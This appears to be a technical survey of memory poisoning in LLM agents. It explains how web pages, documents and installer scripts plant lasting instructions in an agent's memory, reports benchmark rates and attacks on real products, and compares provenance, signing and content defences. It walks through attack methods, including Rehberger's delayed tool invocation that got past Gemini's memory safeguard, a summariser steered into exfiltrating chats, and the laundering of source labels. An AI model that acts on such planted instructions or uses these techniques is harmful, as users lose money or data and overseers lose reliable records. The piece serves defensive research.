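# Defending the Persistent Memory of LLM Agents Against Embedded Instructions

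## How agent memory works and how a stored instruction takes effect

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) can call tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, and works through a task in several steps. The model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It can take into account only what is in its context window, the text it processes at one time, and that text is gone when the session ends. Developers therefore give agents persistent memory, which is information an agent saves in one session and can read back in later ones. Each stored item, called a memory record, has a text (the payload, whether harmless or malicious) and metadata such as origin, time and status.

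Memory spares users from repeating themselves and lets an agent build on earlier work, but outsiders can also exploit it. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store malicious or false content that affects its later behaviour. In most of the cases below, the attacker only has to place text where the agent will read it, and never modifies the memory store directly.

### One note, from web page to booking

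Suppose the office manager of a small firm uses an assistant with web access and memory. In March she asks it to summarise a page that compares courier companies. The page's ordinary text includes a sentence claiming that her firm has already approved a carrier, Alder Couriers, and doesn't need to compare prices. The assistant has standing instructions to keep useful facts about the firm, so it writes a note to memory that Alder is the approved carrier. The note stays there for weeks among many true ones, and nobody looks at it.

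In April the manager asks the assistant to send a parcel to a customer. The system searches the store for relevant records, finds the note and copies it into the context window (retrieval). The model reads the request and the note together and books Alder at whatever price Alder charges (action), and the manager sees a completed booking. By now the web page is not in the context, and its owner may have taken it down.

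At each step in this story, the agent did what its developers built it to do, so nothing malfunctioned in the usual sense. The security company Forcepoint published a threat model in August 2026 that describes the same sequence. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, hidden text on a web page becomes a durable "fact" that an agent retrieves in unrelated tasks weeks later.

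In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) define a memory system as a triple M = (S, W, R), where S is the store, W is a write function from the current context to a change in the store, and R is a retrieval function from a query to a subset of the stored entries. An attack on the write step succeeds if the new store S′ contains the attacker's target instruction t, or a paraphrase with the same meaning. The definition does not require W or R to consider where a text came from, and Dash and colleagues report that current systems have no robust mechanism for tracking this.

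### The stores and who writes to them

The simplest store is a text file that the agent program loads at the start of every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps such files for each project. In the version Cisco examined, the program copied their first 200 lines directly into the system prompt, which holds the agent's foundational instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, loads files that describe its character and safety boundaries, as VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) explains. The agent and the user both write to such files, but any program that runs with the user's permissions can too. Because the file loads every session, an instruction in it needs no matching query to take effect.

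A vector database retrieves records by their similarity to a request. The agent usually writes these records itself, or a background process extracts them from the conversation. An encoder model turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings have embeddings that are close together. When a request comes in, the system computes its embedding q and returns the records whose embeddings r score highest, often by cosine similarity, q·r / (|q||r|). The score measures only relatedness, so a false note about couriers can rank as high as a true one.

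A knowledge graph stores records as relations between things, such as (the firm, "has approved carrier", Alder). A model extracts these relations from conversations or documents, and retrieval follows the links outward from whatever the request mentions. Extraction loses the original wording and the surrounding text unless the designer saves a pointer back to them.

When the context window fills up or a session ends, many agents also have a model summarize the history and save the result, which developers call compaction. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) describes how this works in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents on Amazon's cloud. At the end of a session, a model extracts the user's goals and the agent's actions, and the service saves the summary under an identifier that usually belongs to one user. In later sessions, the service inserts that summary into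 the agent's instructions. Developers can retain these memories for up to 365 days. The summarizing model's input includes everything that passed through the session, including fetched web pages.

### Prompt injection, and what storage adds to it

Prompt injection is text that causes a model reading it to follow someone other than its user or operator. It is possible because an LLM receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, with no structural boundary between what it should obey and what it should only process. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text is in a page, document or email that the model reads during a task. How often models obey such text varies a good deal.

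If an agent has no memory, the attacker's text must be in the context each time it is to have an effect, and the attacker has to start again once the session closes. Dash and colleagues stress that memory poisoning needs only one successful write. After that, the agent's own retrieval system delivers the text, even if the attacker is absent. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, as saying that the later conversation may be one "the attacker has nothing to do with".

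The context of the text also changes. In March the courier sentence was part of a stranger's web page, so a careful agent could have discounted it. In April the same claim appears as one of the agent's own notes, possibly inside the system prompt. A check on the March session alone would have found a correct summary and no suspicious act. For this reason, Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* followed 2,614 simulated attacks over several steps.

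### Four ways in and six kinds of attack

Dash and colleagues, most of them at Huawei Canada, sort memory writes into four channels according to what triggers the write and what determines its content.

1. In an explicit instruction-executed write, something in the input directs the agent to save a piece of information, and the agent stores it as given, without weighing it.
2. In a system prompt-driven write, the developer has left a standing policy, typically a vague one about keeping relevant or important information, and the model judges whether incoming content satisfies it.
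3. In a compaction-driven write, a full context window or the end of a session sets off a summary, and the summarising model chooses what survives.
4. In an experience-to-procedure write, the agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable skill, a set of steps that it will load and follow next time.

They find nine weaknesses behind these channels. Two are in the model, which does not separate instructions from data and loses track of which source contributed what. Two are in the prompts, where retention policies are vague and compaction prompts lack an instruction to keep trusted and untrusted material apart. The other five are in the architecture. Nothing validates a record between the decision to write it and the write itself. All sources share one context, and an outsider can trigger compaction by supplying enough text. Skills are saved without inspection, and an agent that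 refines its own skills treats every step that ran without error as confirmed, including planted steps.

The attacker in this scheme is weak. They cannot read or edit the memory, pose as the user or see the model's reasoning, and they do not know which model is running. They can only put content where the agent will come across it. Dash and colleagues distinguish six classes of attack, which the courier example can illustrate harmlessly:

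- Explicit command insertion (channel 1): a page asks its reader to remember a liking for Alder.
- Conditional command insertion (channel 1): the page asks for the same note, to be saved once the user next answers "yes" to something.
- Salience-driven compaction poisoning (channel 3): a long document mentions Alder as the usual carrier in five different wordings, and the summariser takes the repetition for importance.
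- Policy-conformant fact injection (channel 2): a page states as plain fact that firms in the district ship with Alder, and asks for nothing.
- False precedent insertion (channel 2): a file contains the log of a shipment that never took place, in which somebody chose Alder and the parcel arrived on time.
- Skill-procedure insertion (channel 4): a how-to guide has "open Alder's website" among its steps, and the agent saves the whole sequence as its shipping routine.

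The first three are strong-signal attacks because they leave a command, a condition or a repetition in the raw text, which a classifier could in principle detect. The other three are weak-signal attacks. For example, a planted sentence saying that local firms use Alder looks the same as a true one.

### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones, to measure how well these attacks work. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES, with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Each case has two stages. In the first, the agent carries out a task whose material contains the payload, and an LLM judge then checks the memory for the target instruction. In the second, a new session opens with a related question, and the judge decides whether the agent's answer or action reflects what the attacker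 planted.

The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of attempts in which the write succeeds, whereas the term usually means the share in which the attacker's intended effect occurs. The paper reports that later effect separately, and only for cases in which the write succeeded. The table adds the product of the two rates as an estimate for the whole chain. All figures are percentages.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: effect, once written | OpenClaw: whole chain | HERMES: written | HERMES: effect, once written | HERMES: whole chain |
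|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25 | 44.23 | 8.1 | 42.67 | 86.33 | 36.8 |
| Conditional command | 67.89 | 13.79 | 9.4 | 76.00 | 92.76 | 70.5 |
| Salience-driven compaction | 45.10 | 11.31 | 5.1 | 85.17 | 69.86 | 59.5 |
| Policy-conformant fact | 8.33 | 5.93 | 0.5 | 64.50 | 42.12 | 27.2 |
| False precedent | 31.67 | 11.72 | 3.7 | 73.33 | 35.45 | 26.0 |
| Skill procedure | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33 | 61.67 | 36.0 |

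Averaged over the classes, the whole chain works in about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and about 43% on HERMES. Both agents ran on the same model, so the gap must come from the software around it. HERMES saves more readily and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also places a snapshot of its memory in the system prompt at the start of each session, so a poisoned record is present even if nothing retrieves it. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent invokes a search tool. This limits the conditional attack, which gets its record written in two thirds of attempts on OpenClaw. Only about one in seven of those records has any later effect.

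These rates come from laboratory tests, whose artificial conditions bias the results in both directions. The follow-up question was always related to the planted record, which makes attacks look more successful. In the other direction, the benchmark put the payload for email, chat and web tasks in a block labelled as untrusted external data, which real systems do not always do. Only one model was tested, so the rates could be quite different for others. The ranking of the two designs seems more reliable than the percentages.

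Dash and colleagues also tested four existing prompt injection defences on the same cases. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as a guard, had the best balance between detecting attacks and avoiding false positives. It flagged 67.67% of malicious items, with a false positive rate of 1.00%. It caught 84.44% of strong-signal attacks but only 42.50% of weak-signal ones. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help.

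*Memory injection attacks on LLM agents via query-only interaction* (Dong et al., 2025) had already introduced MINJA, an attack that plants records in an agent's memory through ordinary use. The attacker is another user of an agent whose users share one memory. They send queries with hints that lead the agent to produce and save reasoning linking the victim's topic to the attacker's goal, then gradually remove the hints over successive queries until the saved records resemble normal ones. Under idealised conditions, the injection succeeded in over 95% of attempts and the attack as a whole in about 70%. Giving each user a separate memory would block this route. MPBench excludes shared memories, so its figures cannot be compared with MINJA's.

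### Demonstrations on real products

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the conditional attack on Google's Gemini assistant in February 2025. Gemini generally declined to use sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while processing untrusted material. Rehberger's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published on Embrace The Red, describes how he bypassed this restriction. A document led Gemini to end its summary with a condition and a friendly question. When the user answered, Gemini processed the save as the user's own request and stored several false personal details. Gemini displays a notice with a link to the stored entries when it saves something, so an attentive user could notice the false details. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. Nassi, Cohen and Yair later demonstrated 14 attack scenarios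 against Gemini-powered assistants, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and listed permanent memory poisoning as one of five threat classes.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked the summary instead, in a proof of concept published in October 2025 using a travel chatbot built on Amazon Bedrock Agents. The victim gives the bot a link to a page containing invisible text, arranged so that the summarising model mistakes part of it for its own instructions. The bot behaves normally during that session because the hidden text has no bearing on the user's question. The summary written at the end carries the attacker's instruction into memory, and in later sessions the bot uses its web tool to send the user's conversation to an outside server. The researchers had left Bedrock's filter, Guardrails, switched off. Amazon replied that Guardrails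 with its prompt-attack policy protects effectively against this attack. The experiment shows that text on a web page can enter memory through the summary and cause a leak, but not how often this would work on a defended system.

Cisco's attack on Claude Code instead began with running code. A user asked the agent to set up a software project and approved the installation of its packages, one of which ran a script as it installed. The script overwrote the memory files of every project, changed the agent's global configuration, and added a setting that turned automatic memory back on if the user had disabled it. Claude Code then gave insecure advice on where to store a secret key, without any warning. A Cisco researcher calls the finding MemoryTrap in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, from the software security non-profit OWASP. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks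 spread across sessions and users* (2026) describes how one poisoned object could reach other sessions, users and subagents.

Anthropic has since removed user memories from the system prompt, in version 2.1.50. It told Cisco that it regards the user of the machine, and so any script running as that user, as fully trusted, and that users must vet what they install. This position has some merit, since an attacker who can already run code has many other options. But memory also gave the attacker persistence in a form that looks like project guidance.

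Attempts to plant instructions in an assistant's memory also occur outside research demonstrations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February on web pages with "Summarize with AI" buttons. The button's link opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which requests the summary and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Free tools generate the buttons. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. The effect varied by assistant and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported earlier. The planted sentence arrives in the user's own input field although the user never wrote it, which matters for any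 defence that relies on an instruction's origin.

### Use by real attackers as of late 2026

In November 2026 O'Flaherty wrote that researchers are now warning about memory poisoning. The known cases outside the laboratory are mostly commercial or odd. VirusTotal analysed an OpenClaw add-on that presents itself as a religion for AI and a "benign memetic virus". Its installer writes reminders into the files that the agent loads at every start, and these can remain after the add-on is deleted. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw add-ons, judged 49 likely malicious and described one of them as poisoning the agent's memory. VirusTotal thought a closely related add-on by the same author looked like an art project or a social experiment.

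Criminals have planted commands in agents' configuration files, an attack similar to planting instructions in memory. *ChainDrop* (Fogel, 2026) reports that a credential-stealing campaign of the same name, aimed at developers, adds a start-up command to Claude Code's configuration. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* describes a class of worms that targets such files. A start-up command runs code directly, whereas a memory record works only if a model reads it and acts on it. In both cases, the attackers want a foothold that outlasts the session.

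Injected instructions, which could be used to poison an agent's memory, are also already present on web pages, though they are rare. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, roughly one page per 100,000 addresses. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser never displays. Google ran a similar search over a public archive of the web. According to SecurityWeek, it found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search-engine optimisation and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* attributes most of the findings to individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking. Both surveys looked for prompt injection in general, so neither shows how many of these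 instructions target memory. Successful poisonings may also be undercounted, since a victim who gets a bad recommendation has little reason to connect it to a web page from a month earlier.

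## What provenance, freshness and content checks each decide

In April, when the assistant in the courier example finds its note about Alder, the software around the model can check the record before the model reads it. A provenance check examines the channel the record arrived on and, in more careful systems, the earlier material it was derived from. A freshness check uses the record's dates and status to determine whether it has expired or been revoked or replaced. A content check evaluates the text itself, using rules, a classifier or a language model.

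These checks can disagree because they use different inputs. Provenance and freshness checks must give the same result for two records with the same origin, date and status, even if one contains a delivery address and the other a planted command. Content inspection that receives only the text must treat "the firm ships with Alder" the same way whether the manager typed it or it came from a stranger's web page, and whether or not she cancelled the contract last week. None of the checks verifies that the firm actually ships with Alder.

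*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) explicitly separates trust from accuracy in Aegis, an open-source memory layer that gives every record a trust level according to its channel. A record may be accurate or wrong whether or not it is trusted. Software can assign the trust level because nobody has to know first whether the record is true.

### Five records under three checks

The table applies the checks to five records that the manager's assistant might hold. "Caught" means a check marks the record as untrusted, out of date or suspicious. The system still has to decide whether to drop the record, rank it lower or limit what it can trigger.

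| Record | Provenance | Freshness | Content inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preference: the manager asked for morning collections | Passes: came from the user | Passes | Passes |
| Copied command: a web page told its reader to save Alder as the preferred courier | Caught: came from a web page | Passes: recent, never revoked | Usually caught: the text contains a command |
| Revoked policy: the manager once allowed uninsured parcels, then withdrew the rule | Passes: came from the user | Caught, if the system stored the revocation and checks it on reading | Passes: reads like any other policy |
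| False fact: a web page stated that firms in the district ship with Alder | Caught: came from a web page | Passes | Passes: a plain statement |
| Own summary: the assistant summarised that page and noted that local firms use Alder | Passes if the label names the writer; caught if it names the page | Passes | Passes |

Provenance checks cannot catch the revoked policy. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with an organisation's old rule and its replacement. The old rule passes every provenance check "by construction", because the organisation wrote it. Only a validity check when the memory is read can catch it, and none of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. Whether a policy should be used can also depend on the request. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that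 a former policy may be relevant to a historical audit but ineligible as guidance for today's task.

The false fact's origin is the only evidence against it. Karunanidhi stored 360 plainly worded false statements in a test memory, and a four-stage content screen refused none of them. The statements had no flaw except being false, so a scanner would need the correct answers to detect them.

Whether the system trusts a summary written by the agent depends on what it records as the summary's origin. If the label names whoever performed the write, a stranger's claim repeated in the summary is labeled as the agent's own. Researchers call this laundering, and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) treats it, rather than detection, as the central problem of memory integrity. To address it, *MemLineage* (2026) keeps a chain of ancestors for each record. A record with an external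 ancestor can count as trusted only if every step from that ancestor passes a set threshold.

Content inspection alone stops only the copied command. Adding a freshness check also stops the revoked policy, but the false fact and its summary still get through. Combining content inspection with a provenance check instead stops the copied command and the false fact, but not the revoked policy or the summary. All three checks together still let the summary through if its label lists the agent as the source.

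If the system tracks each record's ancestors, provenance and freshness checks together catch all four bad records without any check of their content. But they would also catch a correct telephone number that the assistant copied from a courier's website. They would miss bad content that arrives through a trusted channel, such as the prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which a provenance check would label as the user's own.

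### What a signature can prove

Many designs strengthen provenance with cryptography. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a signed record whose metadata would link it to the user's original intent, the tool call that produced the text and the permission for the write. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, would reveal any later change. This check processes the text only to confirm that nobody altered it, so text that was already malicious when the system signed it would still pass. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes the same point about tamper-evident formats in general.

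*SMSR* (2026), which proposes signing memory records, distinguishes two attacks on a simulated company assistant. In one, the attacker writes false policies directly into the database, where they lack a valid signature. In the other, a legitimate user plants a false policy through normal conversation, and the system signs it. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, measured a related case, in which the attacker controls a component with permission to write. On all three models they tested, attacks succeeded about as often with signing as with no defence.

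Establishing that a record is true takes evidence from outside the record. Rahman and Kim provide this evidence for one narrow kind of claim, that the agent has already carried out a safety step. The code that executes actions writes each completed step to a protected log, and the agent may skip a step only if the log shows it was completed. Rahman and Kim note that changing data needs an expiry rule or a fresh validation, because a validation logged last year would otherwise justify skipping the step forever.

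### Why designers keep the checks apart

Comparing a source field with a list, or an expiry date with the clock, gives the same result every time and requires no understanding of language. It is also fast. *MemLineage* reports an overhead of less than a millisecond per operation. Rahman and Kim's log lookup takes about 1.5 milliseconds with 1,000 entries, compared with roughly 1.2 seconds for one model call.

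Content checks are not always slower than metadata checks, though, because the slow part is judging what the text means. Karunanidhi's rule-based screening reads the text in tens of microseconds, while detectors based on transformer models took around 200 milliseconds.

A deterministic check also supports a stronger claim than a classifier does. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes software outside the model that drops every memory record without a valid signature, so by design none of those records reach the model. A classifier's protection can only be measured as a detection rate, which may fall when attackers change their wording.

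The checks also need to run at different times. The result of a freshness check can change even when the text does not, so the check has to run at every read. A fixed scanner will mostly give the same result for the same text, so a system can scan each entry once, when it is written. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, current defences typically check entries when they are written and do not reassess them. A check at that point cannot catch a later revocation.

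Lin and colleagues' formal definition of write authorisation has the same limit. Every record m must satisfy src(m) ≠ ⊥ and auth_W(src(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1. This means that the record has a known source and that the policy in force when it was written, at time t_w(m), allowed that source to write it. A rule that the manager revokes a month later still meets this condition, because revoking it changes nothing about the original write.

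### What memorywire guarantees

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory operations (remember, recall, forget, merge and expire) so that an agent can move between memory products. Each write can carry a source, an expiry time and a confidence between 0 and 1, but all three fields are optional. If a developer leaves them out, the record has no stated source for a provenance check and no expiry time for a freshness check, and its confidence defaults to 1.0.

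The memorywire format guarantees only that "what the agent wrote is what the agent reads back". If a web page leads the agent to store something false, memorywire will return it unchanged. Munirathinam acknowledges this and puts prompt injection of the calling agent out of scope. The format does not prevent the call that plants a false record, but an operator can identify that call in the log and use the source field to help clean up afterwards.

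If a write carries an approval flag, the system shows a human reviewer how it would change the memory and hides the record from recall until the reviewer accepts it. The flag is off by default. An optional feature learns which patterns the reviewer always approves and then approves them automatically. This saves work, but it could admit a planted record that resembles routine ones.

The threat model lists six adversaries, who respectively plant malicious records, extract private memories through recall, control a storage backend, tamper with the audit log, reach another agent's records, and bypass approval. Some of these adversaries threaten the read-back guarantee. The audit log is append-only because no code in the project edits existing entries, but anyone with write access to the database file can alter them.

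A compromised backend can also return records that the agent never wrote. When memorywire combines results from several stores, its default method ignores the stores' reported scores and uses only ranks. A record at rank r in a store's list, counting from zero, gets a score of 1/(60 + r), and its scores are summed across stores. A record that two honest stores place at or near the top gets about 0.033, while a planted record from one hostile store gets at most about 0.017. In a simulation with two honest stores and one hostile one, no planted records reached the top five, but they made up 80% of the results under an alternative method that takes the highest score from any store. The simulation assumed that the honest stores always ranked the right records first.

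This protection relies on agreement among stores, so it does nothing against a false record that the agent itself wrote. By default, memorywire copies each write to every store, so all of them would agree on the false record.

### A provenance layer that never rejects

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) combines labels and content checks in a five-layer filter called SENTINEL. The filter targets forged reasoning, meaning planted records that look like the agent's own notes and list a safety step as already done. In the paper's main test, an assistant imports patient data without validating it because a planted note lists the validation as complete.

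1. A keyword filter rejects overtly suspicious phrases, such as a command to skip a check.
2. A provenance layer gives each record a taint value according to its declared source: 0.0 for the system or the agent, 0.4 for a tool or an external source, 1.0 for an unknown one. It rejects nothing.
3. A threshold layer rejects records with too much taint. The limit lies just high enough to admit text that comes directly from a tool.
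4. A screening layer looks for a second set of suspicious phrases and rejects records with a high risk score, which it computes from the taint.
5. The Reasoning Guard examines records that resemble reasoning and rejects those with signs of forgery.

The Reasoning Guard combines five signals: decision-log text from an outside source, claims of more past runs than the store contains, a high density of stock phrases, implausibly perfect track records, and formulaic openings. Its score is F = 0.2(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅), and it rejects a record if F exceeds 0.5. Each signal is at most 1, so a rejection requires at least three nonzero signals. The outside-source signal adds at most 0.2, so provenance alone cannot cause a rejection here either.

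Keeping the label separate from the rejection lets the designers tune one without changing the other. But the label is weak because it depends on the source a record declares. The attacker in this study can write to the memory, declares the agent as the source and receives a taint of 0.0. The forged record then passes the next two layers, and only the Reasoning Guard stops it. In the medical test, removing the provenance layer left the attack success rate at 0%, while removing the Reasoning Guard raised it to 100%. The current implementation of SENTINEL runs only the keyword filter and the Reasoning Guard on new records before storing them.

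SENTINEL therefore detects forged reasoning by its wording. Karamchandani and colleagues found no false positives among 326 harmless records, but they also report that the Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection against a paraphrasing attacker who knew its patterns. Rahman and Kim, who propose a competing defence, found the same with their own reproduction of SENTINEL. Their reproduction also dropped genuine log entries that used the same vocabulary as the forgeries, so the agent lost between a third and a half of its legitimate operations.

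### How "authentic and recent" comes to mean "safe"

When a record passes a check, the rest of the system may receive only that result. A record with a valid signature, a known source and a current date looks verified, and a developer may then let the model act on it without further controls. Labels and confidence scores make this mistake easier. SENTINEL's provenance layer labels records from the agent "Trusted", and the forged records in that study also carry the trust label VERIFIED, which the attacker filled in. In memorywire, a false statement saved with default settings has a confidence of 1.0.

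The note about Alder would pass these checks even though its claim is false. The assistant itself wrote it only a few weeks ago, and nobody has changed it since.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it. A complete trace can show that the agent booked Alder because of the note, but the note is not evidence that the firm approved Alder. Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction for when the agent acts on memory. Even if the write was authorised, the system must check whether the stored value has a factual basis and whether the agent has permission to act on it.

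A clean scan can mislead in the same way. If Aegis had labeled every record safe that passed its content screen, it would have given that label to all 360 of Karunanidhi's false statements.

### What a specification should say about unscanned text

Leaving text unscanned can be reasonable if the documentation states this where developers will see it. The documentation for a store that checks only metadata might read: "This store checks who wrote a record and whether the record has expired or been revoked or replaced. It does not examine the text. A record that passes may be false and may contain instructions that affect any model that reads it." memorywire's threat model comes close to such a statement.

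The specification should also settle some details that determine how much its checks are worth:

- **Who sets the origin label.** In Aegis, a caller cannot declare a trust level above its own. In SENTINEL, a record's declared source determines its taint.
- **What happens when a field is missing.** If a record has no source or expiry date, the specification should state whether it passes. The signature check in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* drops unsigned records.
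- **Which channels the checks cover.** The same paper points out that signing memory records does nothing about false content in a tool's output, which reaches the model by another route.
- **When each check runs.** A promise to check validity on writing does not cover a rule that the user revokes later.
- **How anyone tested the content checks, if there are any.** A detection rate should come with its false positive rate and a note on whether the attackers knew how the detector worked. SENTINEL's 0% attack success rate in the medical test came from attackers who did not.

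## Recording where each memory came from

A provenance check catches the note about Alder only if the note's label names the web page and not the assistant. To get that label right, the software around the model has to do four things:

1. Authenticate the channel. Before recording that a text came from the firm's accounting system, the software must confirm that the accounting system really sent it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* suggests connections in which both sides present certificates, access tokens that work for only one service, or signed tool responses.
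2. Assign the origin label at the moment of writing, from the channel alone. A web page that contains the words "confirmed by the user" is still a web page.
3. Keep the label out of the model's reach. The model may propose the text of a memory, but the write function should give it no way to supply or change the origin.
4. Carry the label through every summary, copy and merger. A record made from several sources takes the label of the least trusted one.

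The channel through which a text arrives can be misleading about who wrote it. With "Summarize with AI" buttons, for example, the software has to distinguish what the user typed from what a link filled in. The label also has to identify the source of the text rather than who triggered the write to memory, since the user triggered it in Rehberger's attack on Gemini.

Designs also differ in how finely they grade origins. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* proposes a system called TMA-NM, which distinguishes four origins: user, trusted tool, agent and untrusted external. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ranks six levels from least to most trusted: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. In the six-level design, a record counts as user-confirmed only if the interface logged a confirmation, and a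 record with no stated source counts as unknown.

### What a signed record contains

Someone with access to the database could change a label after the software assigned it. A signature makes such a change detectable. An appendix to *Clawed and Dangerous* lists the fields of its signed record, using a programmer's preference for one testing tool over another as the example. The record is an illustration, not a deployable format.

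| Group | Fields | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Text, hash of the text | The user prefers a certain tool for all Python projects in this workspace |
| Provenance | Session, user's request, step in the agent's plan, tool and call that produced the text, hash of the permission token, policy that allowed the write, trust label | Request: set up testing preferences. Tool: a file reader. Label: "user-preference:trusted" |
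| Timestamps | Created, expires, last retrieved | Expires one year after creation |
| Integrity | Signer, algorithm, signature, certificate chain | The platform's memory service, using Ed25519 |
| Retrieval policy | Quarantine, confidence, maximum number of retrievals, use in other sessions | Not in quarantine, high confidence, other sessions allowed |

One provenance field lists a file reader as the source of the text, but another labels the text a trusted user preference. The agent apparently inferred this preference from a project file, so anyone who can edit the project's files could have planted it.

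The signature would still verify, because it proves only that the platform's memory service signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. The label may have been wrong when the record was signed, and the text may be unsafe for an agent to act on.

A real system should sign the label and the dates as well as the text, because otherwise an intruder could change the label without changing the text.

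The signing key needs protection too. In Cisco's attack on Claude Code, signatures would have exposed the overwritten memory files if the key had been kept in a separate service, but only if the installation script couldn't get that service to sign on the user's behalf.

Few published designs do even this much. *Clawed and Dangerous* reviewed literature up to March 2026, and none of the 12 defences it compared covered memory integrity. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few reported traces that reveal tampering.

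### What SMSR certifies

*SMSR* attaches a tag to every record that passes through the normal write path:

tag = HMAC_K(text ‖ session identifier ‖ time)

The server uses HMAC-SHA256 with a secret key to compute a hash, called a tag, for each memory record. When the agent retrieves memories, the server recomputes each tag and drops any record whose stored tag doesn't match. An attacker without the key has at most a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing a valid tag for a record.

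The formula has no field for the channel, so a valid tag shows that a record entered through the normal write path in a particular session, but not whether its content came from the user or from a web page the agent read. Changing the key also invalidates every older record, so an operator who replaces a leaked key loses the agent's history unless someone reviews and re-signs it.

In tests with 15 questions about company policy, signing cut the success rate of false policies written directly into the database from 93–100% to zero. It did nothing against false policies that a legitimate user planted through conversation, which still succeeded 93–100% of the time.

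For these signed attacks, SMSR adds a vote, and its certificate applies to the vote. The system retrieves the m best-matching records with valid tags and draws k of them at random. The model answers the question using only those k, and a second model judges the answer as correct, malicious or neither. The system repeats this n times and returns an answer with the most common verdict. If t of the m records are malicious, a single draw avoids all of them with probability

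p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the worst case, every draw that contains a malicious record yields a malicious answer. The chance that malicious answers win the vote is then at most

δ = Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)^i p^(n − i), summed from i = ⌈n/2⌉ to n.

With m = 20, k = 5, n = 5 and one malicious record, p is 0.75 and the bound δ is 10.4%. The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials with these settings. The bound rises to 40.2% with two malicious records and 68.4% with three. A small store gives less protection because each malicious record makes up a larger share of it. With ten legitimate records, the attack succeeded in 37.8% of trials when there was one malicious record and 92.7% when there were three.

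The certificate limits how often a known number of planted records can win a vote. It does not show whether any individual record is true, and it eventually becomes worthless if a user keeps adding false records. It also relies on the judge. Each test scenario specified a correct and a malicious answer, but a deployed system has no list of such answers, and a judge that could reliably identify malicious answers could simply discard them.

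With n = 5, the vote also requires five answers and five verdicts per question, and it lowered the share of ordinary questions that the agent answered correctly from 90% to 85%. A simpler defence, which compares the model's answers with and without memory, let through only 3.8% of attacks in the same 20-record test, but it provides no bound.

*SMSR* also offers a proof that no deterministic filter can give such a guarantee if it checks only a record's text at retrieval, because an attacker can always write fluent, relevant text that passes. A filter that rejects everything is a counterexample to the claim as stated, but the argument does apply to filters that must admit ordinary prose. It is a reason to record something besides the text when a memory is written.

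### Three routes for laundering a claim

Neither a signature nor an origin label helps if a record can gain a more trusted label as it is passed along. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* identifies three ways this can happen, which the courier example can illustrate.

- The agent's own summary. The assistant's note about the courier page passes for its own work.
- An echo from a trusted tool. The assistant passes the page to the firm's own document converter. The converter returns the claim about Alder as the output of an authenticated company tool.
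- False agreement. Three websites, all run by Alder, state that local firms use Alder. The assistant now has three records that support each other, and a system that counts sources takes them for a consensus.

Xu and colleagues measured the first route by having language models condense observations, including attacker-controlled text, into memories and then giving an agent a second task. In scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against tool-using agents, 96–100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. This happened even where few memories led to a forbidden action. In synthetic scenarios with no defence, memories written by Qwen2.5-14B led to an unauthorised action in 93% of malicious cases.

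Filtering the memories for signs of an outside source didn't help once the summary had removed those signs. Most of the models that wrote the memories had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the prompt in the vulnerable condition asked for a helpful memory but didn't mention sources. Larger models with better prompts may preserve the source more often.

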